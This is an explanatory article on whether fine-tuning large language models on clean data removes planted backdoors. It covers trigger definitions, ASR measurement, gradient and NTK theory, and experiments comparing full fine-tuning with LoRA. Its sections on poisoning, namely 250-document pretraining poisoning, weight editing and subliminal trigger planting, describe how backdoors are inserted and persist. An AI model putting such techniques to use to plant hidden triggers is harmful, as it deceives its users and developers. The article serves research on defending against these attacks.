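# Does further training on clean data remove backdoors from large language models?

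## Backdoors, triggers and the idea of training them away

A backdoor in a large language model is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. A backdoored model answers questions, writes code and refuses dangerous requests much as any other model would, but when the trigger is present it may insult the user, insert a security hole into a program, or comply with a request it would normally refuse. Researchers first demonstrated such attacks on image classifiers and later extended them to models that generate text.

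Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write the idea as a conditional policy, a rule that selects one of two behaviours according to the input:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here x is the prompt, y the response, T the trigger, and θ the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The baseline behaviour is $p^b$ and the planted behaviour is $p^t$. The same weights produce both, so there is no separate piece of code to find and delete.

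The simplest trigger is a fixed string, such as a nonsense word or the phrase "Current year: 2024". Other attacks use a sentence structure, a writing style, a topic, or a mention of events that happened after the model was trained. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, therefore treat triggers as a class of conditional patterns that includes fixed strings.

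### How a backdoor gets in

An attacker can insert a backdoor by tampering with the model's pretraining text, the smaller data sets later used to turn it into an assistant, or the weights themselves.

Developers pretrain language models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed in documents that paired a trigger phrase with gibberish. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 such documents but not with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens (the word fragments a model reads).

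The same team also poisoned fine-tuning data, the examples that developers use after pretraining to shape a model's behavior. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, on harmful questions paired with refusals and on harmful questions containing the trigger paired with harmful answers. One model, trained on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96% of the harmful requests that contained the trigger and none of those that didn't.

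Editing a model's weights directly requires full access to the model, as *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) points out. An attacker can get that access by downloading an open model, and can then upload the altered copy under a new name. One such method, BadEdit, changes a small subset of the parameters so that the trigger produces the planted output. It needs only about 15 examples, according to the survey by Li and colleagues. In that survey's own tests, however, weight-editing attacks that had succeeded on earlier models were less effective on newer ones.

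### The defender's position

A company might download an open model to adapt it for customer service. It would have the weights and a modest collection of clean prompts with good answers, but would not know whether the model has a backdoor or what would trigger it. Most research on defences assumes roughly this situation. In *Simulate and Eliminate*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) assume the developer has a small clean data set, which may come from the original training corpus or from elsewhere. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume even less, giving the defender the model files but no information about the trigger or the planted behaviour.

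The company would fine-tune the model anyway, to teach it the firm's products and tone. If that also removed hidden triggers, it would protect the company with no extra work. Otherwise, the company would have trouble noticing them, because tests on ordinary prompts show only how the model behaves without a trigger. *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, made this worry prominent. *Simulate and Eliminate* reports its result as a failure of standard safety training to remove the backdoors.

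Unlike the company, researchers who study this question plant the backdoor themselves, so they know the trigger and can measure what training did to the backdoor. A model deliberately given a known bad behaviour for such tests is called a model organism. Some researchers also assume that the defender knows the trigger because a separate detection step has already found it. This changes the problem considerably, since the defender can then write training examples that contain the trigger.

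### Kinds of further training

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on prompts paired with good answers. It adjusts the weights to make each answer $y$ more probable given its prompt $x$, by minimising $-\sum \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$ over the examples. Full-weight fine-tuning can change every parameter, which takes a lot of memory in a model with billions of them.

Parameter-efficient methods train far fewer numbers than full fine-tuning. The most common, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), freezes each chosen weight matrix W and adds a learned correction BA, where A and B are two thin matrices. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, W has about 16.8 million entries, while a correction of rank 8 has 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Prompt tuning leaves all the original weights unchanged and learns a few "soft" tokens, which are vectors placed before the user's text. Any change in a backdoored model's behaviour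 after prompt tuning therefore comes from the added vectors.

Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better than the other. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used version, raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, using a frozen copy of the model as the reference point. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a scoring rule or a second model gives each one a score, called a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. When the scores come from human judgements, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

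Many authors use "fine-tuning" for all of these, so a report that fine-tuning did or did not remove a backdoor could mean that training changed every weight or that it only added a small file of new weights.

### Measuring a backdoor before and after training

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the planted behaviour. Clean accuracy is the model's performance on inputs without the trigger. Near-trigger accuracy is how often the model behaves normally when an input contains a similar but wrong trigger. It indicates how precisely the backdoor responds to its trigger.

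Backdoors vary in how precisely they respond to their triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested whether random subsets of a trigger's tokens still worked. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time, while the larger Phi-4-mini was less susceptible. Near-trigger accuracy can also change independently of the ASR. In one experiment by Souly and colleagues, further training on clean text quickly brought near-trigger accuracy back to almost 100% while the ASR declined only slowly, so the backdoor became harder to set off by accident but still worked.

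Suppose an assistant answers short factual questions, and an attacker has trained it to reply "Ask someone else" whenever the prompt contains the words "copper lantern". A tester writes 100 questions with those words and 100 without, then runs both sets before and after further training. The table gives an invented result from before the further training and three possible results from after it.

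| State of the model | Triggered prompts with the planted reply (ASR) | Triggered prompts with a correct answer | Clean prompts with a correct answer (clean accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 96 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| After: backdoor intact | 94 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 91 of 100 |
| After: backdoor gone | 2 of 100 | 88 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| After: model wrecked | 0 of 100 | 4 of 100 | 6 of 100 |

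A company that does not know the trigger can measure only the last column, where a model with an intact backdoor looks the same as one without it. A researcher who reports only the ASR would rank the wrecked model best, even though it stopped saying "Ask someone else" only because it no longer says anything sensible. To measure near-trigger accuracy, the tester would add questions that contain, say, "copper lamp" and count the normal answers. The number of prompts also matters, since zero hits in 100 prompts is still compatible with a true rate of about 3%.

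Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, turn the requirement into a definition. Let τ(x) be the prompt x with the trigger inserted, θ the backdoored model and θ′ the repaired one. Removal then means

$$p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid \tau(x)) \approx p_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \quad \text{and} \quad p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid x) \approx p_\theta(\cdot \mid x).$$

A repaired model answers a triggered prompt as though the trigger were absent, and it answers ordinary prompts as before. Both conditions concern only outputs, so other tests are needed to establish whether the underlying mechanism is gone or just inactive.

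Some real defences fail the second condition. Kim and colleagues tested CROW, which fine-tunes on clean data with an added penalty on differences between neighbouring layers. On Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, it cut the average ASR over six backdoors from 99.5% to 5%. But the model's capability scores also fell by 14.8% relative to their earlier level, and its rate of harmful responses rose by almost 20 percentage points. *BackFlush* (2026) compares a larger group of defences and finds that some keep clean accuracy near 99% while others reduce it to about 80%. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) also measures triggered accuracy (the third column of the table), which directly distinguishes a repaired model from a wrecked one.

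Studies measure clean accuracy in different ways. For a backdoor that switches the model's language from English to German, Souly and colleagues count an untriggered output as accurate if it does not switch, even if it is English gibberish. *Simulate and Eliminate* instead uses scores on general-knowledge and science questions, which require meaningful answers. Even a real drop in such scores has to be compared against a baseline, because further training can lower them by itself. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 examples with no poison, its score on an easy science test fell from 95% to 50%, partly because it stopped giving its answers as the letters the test required.

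### Clean data and corrective data

*A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) says that backdoors planted by training on poisoned data may be "easily erased by fine-tuning". In *Simulate and Eliminate*, however, supervised fine-tuning had almost no effect on them. Much of the apparent disagreement in this literature relates to what the further training data contained.

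Here, clean data means benign examples without the trigger. Corrective data pairs the trigger, or the planted behaviour, with a good answer. For example, someone who knows that "copper lantern" sets off the bad reply can put those words into ordinary questions and train the model on the right answers. Li, Chen and colleagues call this overwrite supervised fine-tuning. They planted a backdoor in two open models, Llama2-7b and Qwen1.5-4b, that made them answer "You are stupid" after the phrase "Current year 2023". Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on clean examples left the ASR between 94.9% and 99.9%, and DPO left it above 99%. Overwrite fine-tuning reduced it to 0.02% or less.

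Kim and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison, training on the same 100 clean examples with the same settings twice, once without the trigger and once with the trigger inserted into each prompt. For a backdoor that makes the model refuse harmless requests, the attack success rate (ASR) was 92% to 100% after training without the trigger and 0.5% after training with it. For a backdoor that produces an insult, training without the trigger cut the ASR from 100% to between 0% and 22.5%. Clean data without the trigger therefore works sometimes, depending partly on the planted behaviour.

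Their third backdoor inserts a secret key into computer code. Corrective training mostly failed here too, leaving an ASR of 84% to 91.5%. The attack's design may explain why. The backdoor fires only when the trigger accompanies a request for code, and the team had trained the model to answer other triggered requests normally. The corrective examples used the right trigger phrase but put it into general instructions, so they seldom paired it with a request for code.

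Corrective data does not need to contain the trigger. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned models that had the German-switching backdoor on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training that pairs harmful requests with harmless replies. About 100 such examples brought the ASR of poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo models below 30%, and 2,000 brought the ASR of Pythia, an open research model, almost to zero. Continued pretraining of Pythia on clean text had weakened the same kind of backdoor only gradually. The two Pythia experiments differ in training method as well as data, so this comparison is less exact than the one with 100 matched examples.

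A defender who doesn't know the trigger can sometimes create a substitute. If the planted response is known, the method in *Simulate and Eliminate* freezes the model and uses prompt tuning to learn soft tokens that make it produce that response. It then freezes the soft tokens and trains the model to give good answers when they are present. This reduced the real trigger's attack success rate (ASR) to below 0.4%. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), the defender plants a second backdoor with a trigger they choose, then trains it away with corrective data. This also reduced the unknown trigger's ASR to about 1%, but the result depended on the two backdoors having the same kind of task.

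Whether a data set is corrective depends on the backdoor. English answers to German questions are corrective for a backdoor that switches the model's replies to German, but they are only clean data for one that inserts a key into code. The company with the downloaded model cannot tell whether its own data is corrective. Its customer-service examples will almost certainly lack the trigger, and they will relate to the planted behaviour only by chance.

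## Theory: why data without the trigger puts little pressure on the triggered behaviour

Fine-tuning a backdoored model on customer-service examples changes the same weights that produce its response to the trigger, so it could weaken the backdoor, strengthen it or leave it unchanged. Which happens depends on whether the weights that matter for customer-service answers also matter for the triggered response. A short calculation makes this precise for a single training step.

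### One step of clean training

The gradient of a quantity lists, for every weight, how fast the quantity rises as that weight rises. Gradient descent computes the gradient of the loss (the error on the training examples) and moves the weights a short distance in the opposite direction. With a learning rate η, which sets the size of the step, a step on clean data changes the weights θ to

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\,\nabla L_{\text{clean}}(\theta).$$

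Let g(θ) be a measure of the triggered behaviour, such as the log-probability of the planted reply to a triggered prompt. Its value after the step is approximately

$$g(\theta') \approx g(\theta) - \eta\,\nabla g(\theta)\cdot\nabla L_{\text{clean}}(\theta).$$

The dot denotes the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. This term is the whole effect of the clean step on the triggered behaviour, apart from corrections of order η², which are tiny when the steps are small. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) derives an equivalent formula and measures the two gradients in coding agents.

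The inner product of the two gradients is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so it is close to zero if either gradient is short or if the two are nearly at right angles. The clean gradient is short when the model already fits the clean data, for example when a developer trains a chat model on answers much like those it would already give. If a company trains the model on its own examples, which describe new products in a new tone, the clean gradient will not be short at first, so the angle matters more.

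Two random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always close to orthogonal. With n weights, the cosine of the angle between them is typically around 1/√n, or 0.001 for a million weights. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove a related result about safety training in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*. If a model's safe behaviour depends on d directions out of n, a random update puts only about d/n of its squared length into them. For 1,000 directions in a model with 8 billion weights, that is one part in 8 million.

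Clean and triggered prompts share a language and often a format, so in practice their gradients are not random. The inner product of these gradients can also be positive or negative. If a change that improves the clean answers also makes the planted reply more likely, clean training strengthens the backdoor.

### A backdoor in one neuron

A model with two weights is enough to show the effect. Suppose it shows some behaviour with probability

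$$p = \sigma(b + v\,t), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where t is 1 if the prompt contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The sum b + vt is called the logit. The weight b affects every prompt, while v matters only when the trigger is present. With b = −2 and v = 6, the probability is 0.119 on ordinary prompts and 0.982 on triggered ones.

Let y be 1 if the training answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. For the usual loss, the two gradients are

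$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = p - y, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = (p - y)\,t.$$

Every clean example has t = 0, so the gradient for v is exactly zero, however many examples there are and whatever their answers. If about 12% of the clean answers show the behaviour, the model already fits them, so the gradient for b also averages zero and neither weight changes on average.

Many training recipes include weight decay, which shrinks each weight by a small proportion at every step. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 0.01, each step multiplies v by 0.99999. After 10,000 steps v is about 5.43, and if b is still −2 the triggered probability is about 0.97. LoRA training usually lacks even this slight effect, because the decay applies to the added matrices and not to the frozen weights.

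Now suppose none of the clean answers shows the behaviour. The gradient for b is then p, so training lowers b, which also lowers the triggered probability. The table shows plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 and no weight decay.

| Steps | b | v | Probability without the trigger | Probability with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.00 | 6 | 0.119 | 0.982 |
| 1,000 | −2.81 | 6 | 0.057 | 0.961 |
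| 10,000 | −4.65 | 6 | 0.009 | 0.794 |
| 40,000 | −6.00 | 6 | 0.002 | 0.500 |
| 298,000 | −8.00 | 6 | 0.0003 | 0.119 |

Progress slows because the gradient shrinks along with the error on clean prompts. By step 10,000 the model shows the behaviour on fewer than 1% of them, so little error remains to correct. The number of steps also depends on the optimiser. Developers usually train language models with Adam or a variant, which rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. In this example Adam would bring b to −8 in thousands of steps instead of hundreds of thousands. It would still leave v at 6, because a gradient of zero stays zero after rescaling.

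In the last row of the table, the trigger produces the behaviour only 12% of the time, but any later training that raises b will make the trigger more effective again. If new examples show the behaviour on prompts without the trigger, b climbs from −8 to −2 in about 610 steps at the same learning rate, and the triggered probability returns to 0.982. A tester who measured the 12% rate before this training might wrongly conclude that the backdoor had gone.

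Unlike data without the trigger, corrective data pairs triggered prompts with good answers, so t = 1 and y = 0, and the gradient on v starts at 0.982. If other examples hold b at −2, about 1,300 corrective steps reduce v to zero, which makes the triggered probability equal to the ordinary one. Kim and colleagues saw a similar contrast with their refusal backdoor.

### What happens over a whole training run

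Neural networks trained on one task after another often lose the earlier skill, which researchers in continual learning call catastrophic forgetting. In *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues treat the backdoor as the earlier task and training on clean data as the later one, and ask when the backdoor survives.

Their proofs use neural tangent kernel (NTK) theory, which approximates a network's output as a linear function of its weights around a starting point θ₀:

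$$f(x,\theta) \approx f(x,\theta_0) + \nabla f(x,\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

In a linear model the one-step formula is exact, so it also applies to the total change in the weights over a whole training run. If that change is orthogonal to the gradient of the output on every triggered input, the triggered outputs stay the same. This is the paper's first theorem, and it follows almost immediately from the orthogonality assumption.

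Their second result covers gradients that are not orthogonal. Let $r_b$ be the model's average error at producing the planted output, so that a low value means a working backdoor. After clean training the new error $\tilde r_b$ satisfies

$$\tilde r_b \;\le\; 2r_b + C\,\lVert \tilde Y_c\rVert^2\,\lVert \Phi_c^{\top}\Phi_b\rVert_F^2 .$$

Here $\tilde Y_c$ is the gap between the correct clean outputs and the backdoored model's initial outputs. The last factor adds up the squared inner products between gradients on clean inputs and gradients on triggered ones, and C collects the remaining terms. If the model already fits the clean data, $\tilde Y_c$ is small, and if the clean and triggered gradients are nearly orthogonal, the last factor is small. Either condition keeps the backdoor's error low, as long as C is not too large.

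Zhang and colleagues also take a large overlap between the gradients to mean that clean training will weaken the backdoor. The inequality doesn't establish this, because it only gives an upper bound on the error. Even with a large overlap, clean training could leave the backdoor intact or strengthen it, depending on the direction of the clean gradient.

The team tested the idea on ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, using small pictures from ten categories. They trained it for 10 passes over poisoned data, then for 100 passes over clean data only. Accuracy on clean pictures rose from 73% to 91%, so the second stage changed the network substantially, but the ASR was 100% before and after. The angle between the clean and backdoor gradients was 71° after the first stage and 73° after the second. The paper treats about 70° as orthogonal for deep networks. But the cosine of 70° is 0.34, which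 is large enough to matter over 100 passes, so the first theorem can't fully explain why this backdoor survived.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, ask what kind of training would remove a backdoor completely. They count a backdoor as completely removed when the repaired model gives the same outputs as a model that never had it, on both clean and triggered inputs. In the linear approximation, they find that the training has to push the weights back along the direction in which the backdoor moved them, while staying orthogonal to the direction of the clean task.

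Clean fine-tuning does nearly the reverse, since its gradients come from the clean task. In the one-neuron model, the backdoor lies along v and the clean task along b, and clean examples move the weights only along b. Zhu and colleagues instead generate altered inputs that the backdoored model responds to as if they contained the trigger, then train it to answer them correctly. This approximates corrective data for a defender who doesn't have the trigger. They also point out that the two directions are not always orthogonal in practice, and overlap makes the backdoor harder to remove without damaging the model's ordinary abilities.

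### Why real networks forget more than the neuron does

A trigger in a language model has no weight to itself, because the model processes "copper lantern" with the same layers as every other phrase, and the rest of a triggered prompt is ordinary text. To include this sharing in the one-neuron model, let v be a product u·w, where u responds only to the trigger and w also serves ordinary prompts. Clean data still gives u no gradient, but it can change w. If clean training halves w, v falls from 6 to 3, and with b at −2 the triggered probability drops from 0.982 to 0.73. If it raises w by half, v becomes 9 and the probability rises above 0.999. Shared weights therefore make the triggered behaviour easier to change, but clean training may either weaken or strengthen it.

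Gradients also turn as training proceeds. Springer and colleagues set out to explain why fine-tuning on harmless material, such as maths problems, often weakens a model's refusals even though the argument from random directions predicts almost no effect. Their explanation is that an update can start out orthogonal to the sensitive directions, but curvature in the fine-tuning loss then bends the path towards them. Under their assumptions, movement into the sensitive directions grows at least as fast as the square of training time t early in the run, and the damage grows with the square of that movement. They write the lower bound as

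$$\Omega(\lambda\,\gamma^2\,t^4),$$

where λ is the sharpness of the sensitive directions and γ measures how strongly the curvature pushes training into them. Doubling the training time would multiply this bound by 16.

The same process could weaken a backdoor, but the theory is about safety behaviour, and its conclusion depends on γ being greater than zero. In the one-neuron model γ is zero, because the gradient for v stays at zero however b changes. Refusals may be easier to disturb than trigger responses because harmless requests have more in common with harmful requests than with a rare trigger phrase. Nobody has shown this with the geometric theory, though, and a backdoor triggered by a common topic might behave more like a refusal.

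The one-step formula is also less reliable for large updates. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) tracks both the clean loss and the backdoor loss while fine-tuning classifiers that carry four different backdoors. Even with all available clean samples, ordinary fine-tuning tended to leave the weights in what the paper calls a "backdoor region", where the planted response remains easy to produce. Moving the weights further from their starting point lowered the ASR without reducing clean performance. Ordinary fine-tuning can reach a low clean loss close to that starting point, so nothing in particular drives the weights further away.

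Some clean data changes how the model answers every prompt. A data set written entirely in pirate speech, for example, makes pirate speech more likely after a triggered prompt too, which can make the planted reply less likely. This resembles lowering b in the one-neuron model, but without the slowdown in the table, because the clean gradient starts large and stays large until the model speaks like a pirate. If pirate speech becomes more likely than the planted reply, the reply may disappear from the outputs while the part of the model that detects the trigger remains. Further training back towards the old style could then restore the reply.

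A developer can also make the model forget on purpose. *Selective Amnesia* (2022) first trains a backdoored classifier on randomly labelled data, so that it loses both its ordinary skill and the backdoor, then restores the ordinary skill with a small set of clean examples. Random labels make the gap $\tilde Y_c$ in the inequality above very large, so even modest overlap between the gradients can change the triggered outputs substantially. The paper uses an NTK analysis to argue that the second stage won't revive the backdoor, because the ordinary task competes with trigger recognition. A classifier can relearn ten categories from a few examples, but a small clean data set is unlikely to cover the much wider range of abilities that a chat model would have to recover.

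### Why theory cannot give a backdoor's lifetime

These arguments explain why a backdoor persists by default. Data without the trigger contains no direct evidence about what the model should do when the trigger appears, so the triggered behaviour changes only as a side effect of other changes. The arguments can't be used to predict how many steps a particular backdoor will survive. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own formula, since the gradients change after every update and small higher-order effects accumulate. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't calculate even the first step's effect, because one of the two gradients must be computed on triggered prompts.

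The ASR is also a poor measure of how much of a backdoor is left. Over the first 1,000 steps in the table, the logit on triggered prompts fell by a fifth, from 4 to about 3.2, while the probability fell by only 0.02. If testers always took the model's most likely answer, as they often do, the ASR would stay at 100% for about 40,000 steps and then drop to zero, although the weights change smoothly throughout. A study that stopped at 30,000 steps would report that clean training had no effect on the backdoor, while one that stopped at 50,000 would report that it had removed the backdoor completely.

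### When clean examples help to plant a backdoor

Clean data can have the opposite effect if it is part of the training that plants the backdoor. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) tests for subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's unrelated outputs. The researchers had the open model Qwen3-8B write 5,000 lists of numbers under an instruction to answer only in German. The prompts included the user name Michael, which served as the trigger, and the lists contained no German. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on the lists.

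The copy trained only on these 5,000 poisoned lists never answered ordinary questions in German. When the team added 100,000 number lists that the original model had written for other users without the instruction, the new copy answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael and never when it mentioned another name. Longer training did not explain the difference, because training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German. With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, the German rate peaked at 58.7% when 30% of them were poisoned.

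The added data had to resemble the poison. The German rate fell to 0% when the team replaced the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, and also when they removed the names from all the prompts.

The paper explains this with a ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients. It has one feature for the task (continuing a list of numbers) and one for the trigger. In the poisoned data the two always occur together, so the data can't show which of them goes with German. The penalty favours the task, because it is the stronger feature and needs a smaller coefficient to produce the same effect. Clean lists contain the task without the trigger and without the German trait, so they shift the association to the trigger. The share of the trait that the model attributes to the trigger is

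$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)},$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for the same kind of prompt. The constants a and c express the penalty on each feature as a number of examples. With the paper's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 0.76, while 100,000 unrelated ones leave it at 0.03.

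Measurements inside the network fit this account. In a model trained only on poisoned lists, the internal state shifted slightly towards German on every prompt, whether or not it mentioned Michael. In a model trained on the mixture, the shift was about six times as large on prompts that mentioned Michael, and there was barely any shift on other prompts. The regression does not explain every result. For example, Gemma-3-4b-it learned the trait from 50,000 or more poisoned examples with no clean data, although the regression predicts that it should not. Clarke and colleagues describe their model as a simplified hypothesis.

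These experiments concern how a model learns a backdoor. The clean examples helped it do so because they were mixed with poisoned ones in the same training set. The experiments do not show that a company that downloads a finished model and fine-tunes it on clean data alone would strengthen a backdoor already in the weights.

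## Experiments on single-task models: full against parameter-efficient fine-tuning

Researchers first studied this question on models that do a single job, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or negative. A backdoor usually makes such a model give a fixed label, for example "negative", to any review containing the trigger. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) showed in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* that an attacker can alter a pretrained model so that a classifier later fine-tuned from it has a backdoor. They concluded that users need a way to check that downloaded weights are genuine, as they already can for other software.

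Sha, He and colleagues (2022) were more optimistic in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, but their evidence came from image classifiers. When a network was built on a poisoned pretrained image encoder, fine-tuning all of it for a new task cut the ASR from 99.8% to 12.7% in one pass over the clean data. Ordinary fine-tuning worked less well on a complete poisoned classifier, where 100 passes reduced the ASR of a simple trigger from 94.5% to 22.1%. In some cases the backdoor survived even training on a clean version of the model's original data, and the team devised a special learning-rate schedule for these.

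A backdoor could remain even after fine-tuning had lowered the ASR. Fine-tuning cut one classifier's ASR from 95.4% to 7.3%, but two passes over poisoned data brought it back to 93.5%. A classifier that had never had the backdoor needed seven passes to reach a similar level.

Later studies of image models found fine-tuning less effective. The survey *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) describes a study that fine-tuned different combinations of a network's parameters and found all of them largely ineffective. In *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, ordinary fine-tuning weakened only one of four backdoors, BadNets, a classic attack that adds a visible patch to the picture. Testing a defence only on BadNets would therefore overstate its effectiveness.

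### The same backdoors under full fine-tuning and LoRA

Fully fine-tuning a large model takes a lot of computing power, so it matters whether less demanding methods remove backdoors equally well. Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches in *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*. They planted backdoors in LLaMA-7B and in BERT and RoBERTa, two older text models with a few hundred million parameters. They then trained each model on clean data, either in full or with a parameter-efficient method.

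The experiments used three triggers: the meaningless letters "mn", the sentence "I watched this 3D movie", and a sentence structure that opens with a subordinate clause. The team added triggers only to examples that already had the target label, so the poisoned data contained no wrong labels. Every backdoor started with an ASR above 95%.

The clean data came from film reviews (SST-2), product reviews (CR) or sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical (COLA). In half of the experiments the attacker poisoned examples from the same data set, and in the other half the attacker had only a substitute to poison, such as longer film reviews from IMDB. The table gives the ASR after clean training, averaged over the three models and three triggers.

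| Clean data | Source of the poisoned examples | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Substitute data | 43% | 90% |
| SST-2 | Same data set | 66% | 99% |
| CR | Substitute data | 66% | 96% |
| CR | Same data set | 78% | 99% |
| COLA | Substitute data | 79% | 81% |
| COLA | Same data set | 96% | 100% |

Full fine-tuning was more effective than LoRA at removing backdoors on both kinds of review, but it was unreliable. With substitute data and film reviews, it cut the ASR of the sentence trigger to 9% in RoBERTa and 14% in LLaMA, but only to 68% in BERT. On product reviews, the ASR of the same trigger was still 90% in LLaMA. Full fine-tuning on film reviews left the ASR of the letter trigger at 33% in MPT and 99% in Vicuna, two other models with 7 billion parameters.

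Backdoors were harder to remove when the further training used the same data set that had been used to plant them. Zhao, Gan and colleagues suggest that training overwrites less when the data does not change. This is consistent with the gradient argument, since the model already fits the clean data.

The COLA results are hard to interpret. The planted label was 0 in every task, and in the standard release of COLA a 0 marks an ungrammatical sentence. Inserting "mn" makes a grammatical sentence ungrammatical, so even a model without a backdoor should often label it 0. The sentence-structure trigger produces grammatical sentences, and with substitute data its ASR after full fine-tuning was much lower, between 24% and 61%. The paper gives no ASR for models without a backdoor, so readers cannot tell a surviving backdoor from a correct judgement about grammar.

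Results also differed between parameter-efficient methods. P-tuning v1 learns a few soft tokens using a small extra network, and P-tuning v2 trains more parameters. In RoBERTa, with film reviews and substitute data, the average ASR was 90% after P-tuning v1 and 59% after P-tuning v2. Zhao, Gan and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of trainable parameters. However, their learning rates ranged from 0.00002 to 0.002 across methods, and in their checks the learning rate was the one setting that noticeably affected the ASR. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of training more parameters.

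The team also used the persistence of these backdoors to detect triggers. They trained a copy of the backdoored model on clean examples with random labels, which lowered its confidence on ordinary inputs but left it high on triggered ones. They rejected any input on which the copy's confidence exceeded a threshold, typically 0.7. In BERT, this reduced the ASR of the letter trigger from 78% to 1% even when they trained every weight of the copy. The link between trigger and label must have survived full training on random labels, although *Selective Amnesia* found that such training removes backdoors from image classifiers.

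### LoRA on newer models

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation*, used the same triggers on LLaMA3-8B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The paper proposes a defence in which a small clean model teaches the backdoored one, and compares it with plain LoRA training on clean data. All the backdoors had an ASR above 90% before the LoRA training, which ran for five passes over the data at a learning rate of 0.0002. The table shows the ASR after that training, for film reviews and for AG's News, a data set of news items in four categories.

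| Clean data | Trigger | LLaMA3 | Vicuna | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Letters "mn" | 99.8% | 99.8% | 92.9% |
| SST-2 | Fixed sentence | 99.9% | 90.2% | 83.1% |
| SST-2 | Sentence structure | 17.3% | 17.4% | 24.6% |
| AG's News | Letters "mn" | 83.6% | 98.0% | 98.5% |
| AG's News | Fixed sentence | 90.7% | 91.6% | 99.5% |
| AG's News | Sentence structure | 94.8% | 95.2% | 77.6% |

Other parameter-efficient methods did no better. On film reviews with the letter trigger, the ASR was 98% to 100% after P-tuning and 97% to 100% after prompt tuning. LoRA also failed to remove the backdoor when the model had to write text. For a backdoor that made Qwen2.5 summarise radiology reports as "no special concern needed", the ASR after LoRA was still 95.6%.

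The choice of poisoning dataset had a less consistent effect here than in the earlier comparison. When the team planted the letter trigger using SST-2 itself instead of IMDB, the ASR after LoRA rose to 100% in Qwen2.5 but fell to 68% in LLaMA3.

Like the earlier paper, this one attributes the persistence to the small number of parameters that LoRA changes. That can't be the whole explanation, because the team used a rank of 512, which for a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix means training a quarter as many parameters as the matrix contains. The team also varied the rank and found that higher ranks did not remove the backdoor.

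Training all the weights did weaken the backdoor in some models. The paper compares LoRA with a method it labels only "fine-tuning", which presumably changes every parameter. On film reviews with the letter trigger, fine-tuning left an ASR of 7% in LLaMA3, 17% in Vicuna and 81% in Qwen2.5. Vicuna's 17% is far below the 99% that Zhao, Gan and colleagues reported after full fine-tuning with the same trigger and clean data set. Neither paper reports a training detail that would explain the gap.

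### Whether the sentence-structure backdoor was removed

On film reviews, LoRA reduced the sentence-structure trigger's ASR from above 90% to between 17% and 25%. Some of the remaining ASR was probably ordinary error, because it counts positive reviews that the model labels negative, and a model without a backdoor would also mislabel some of them. The three models mislabeled only 3% to 5% of ordinary reviews, but inserting this trigger means rewriting the whole review, which can blur its meaning and make mistakes more common.

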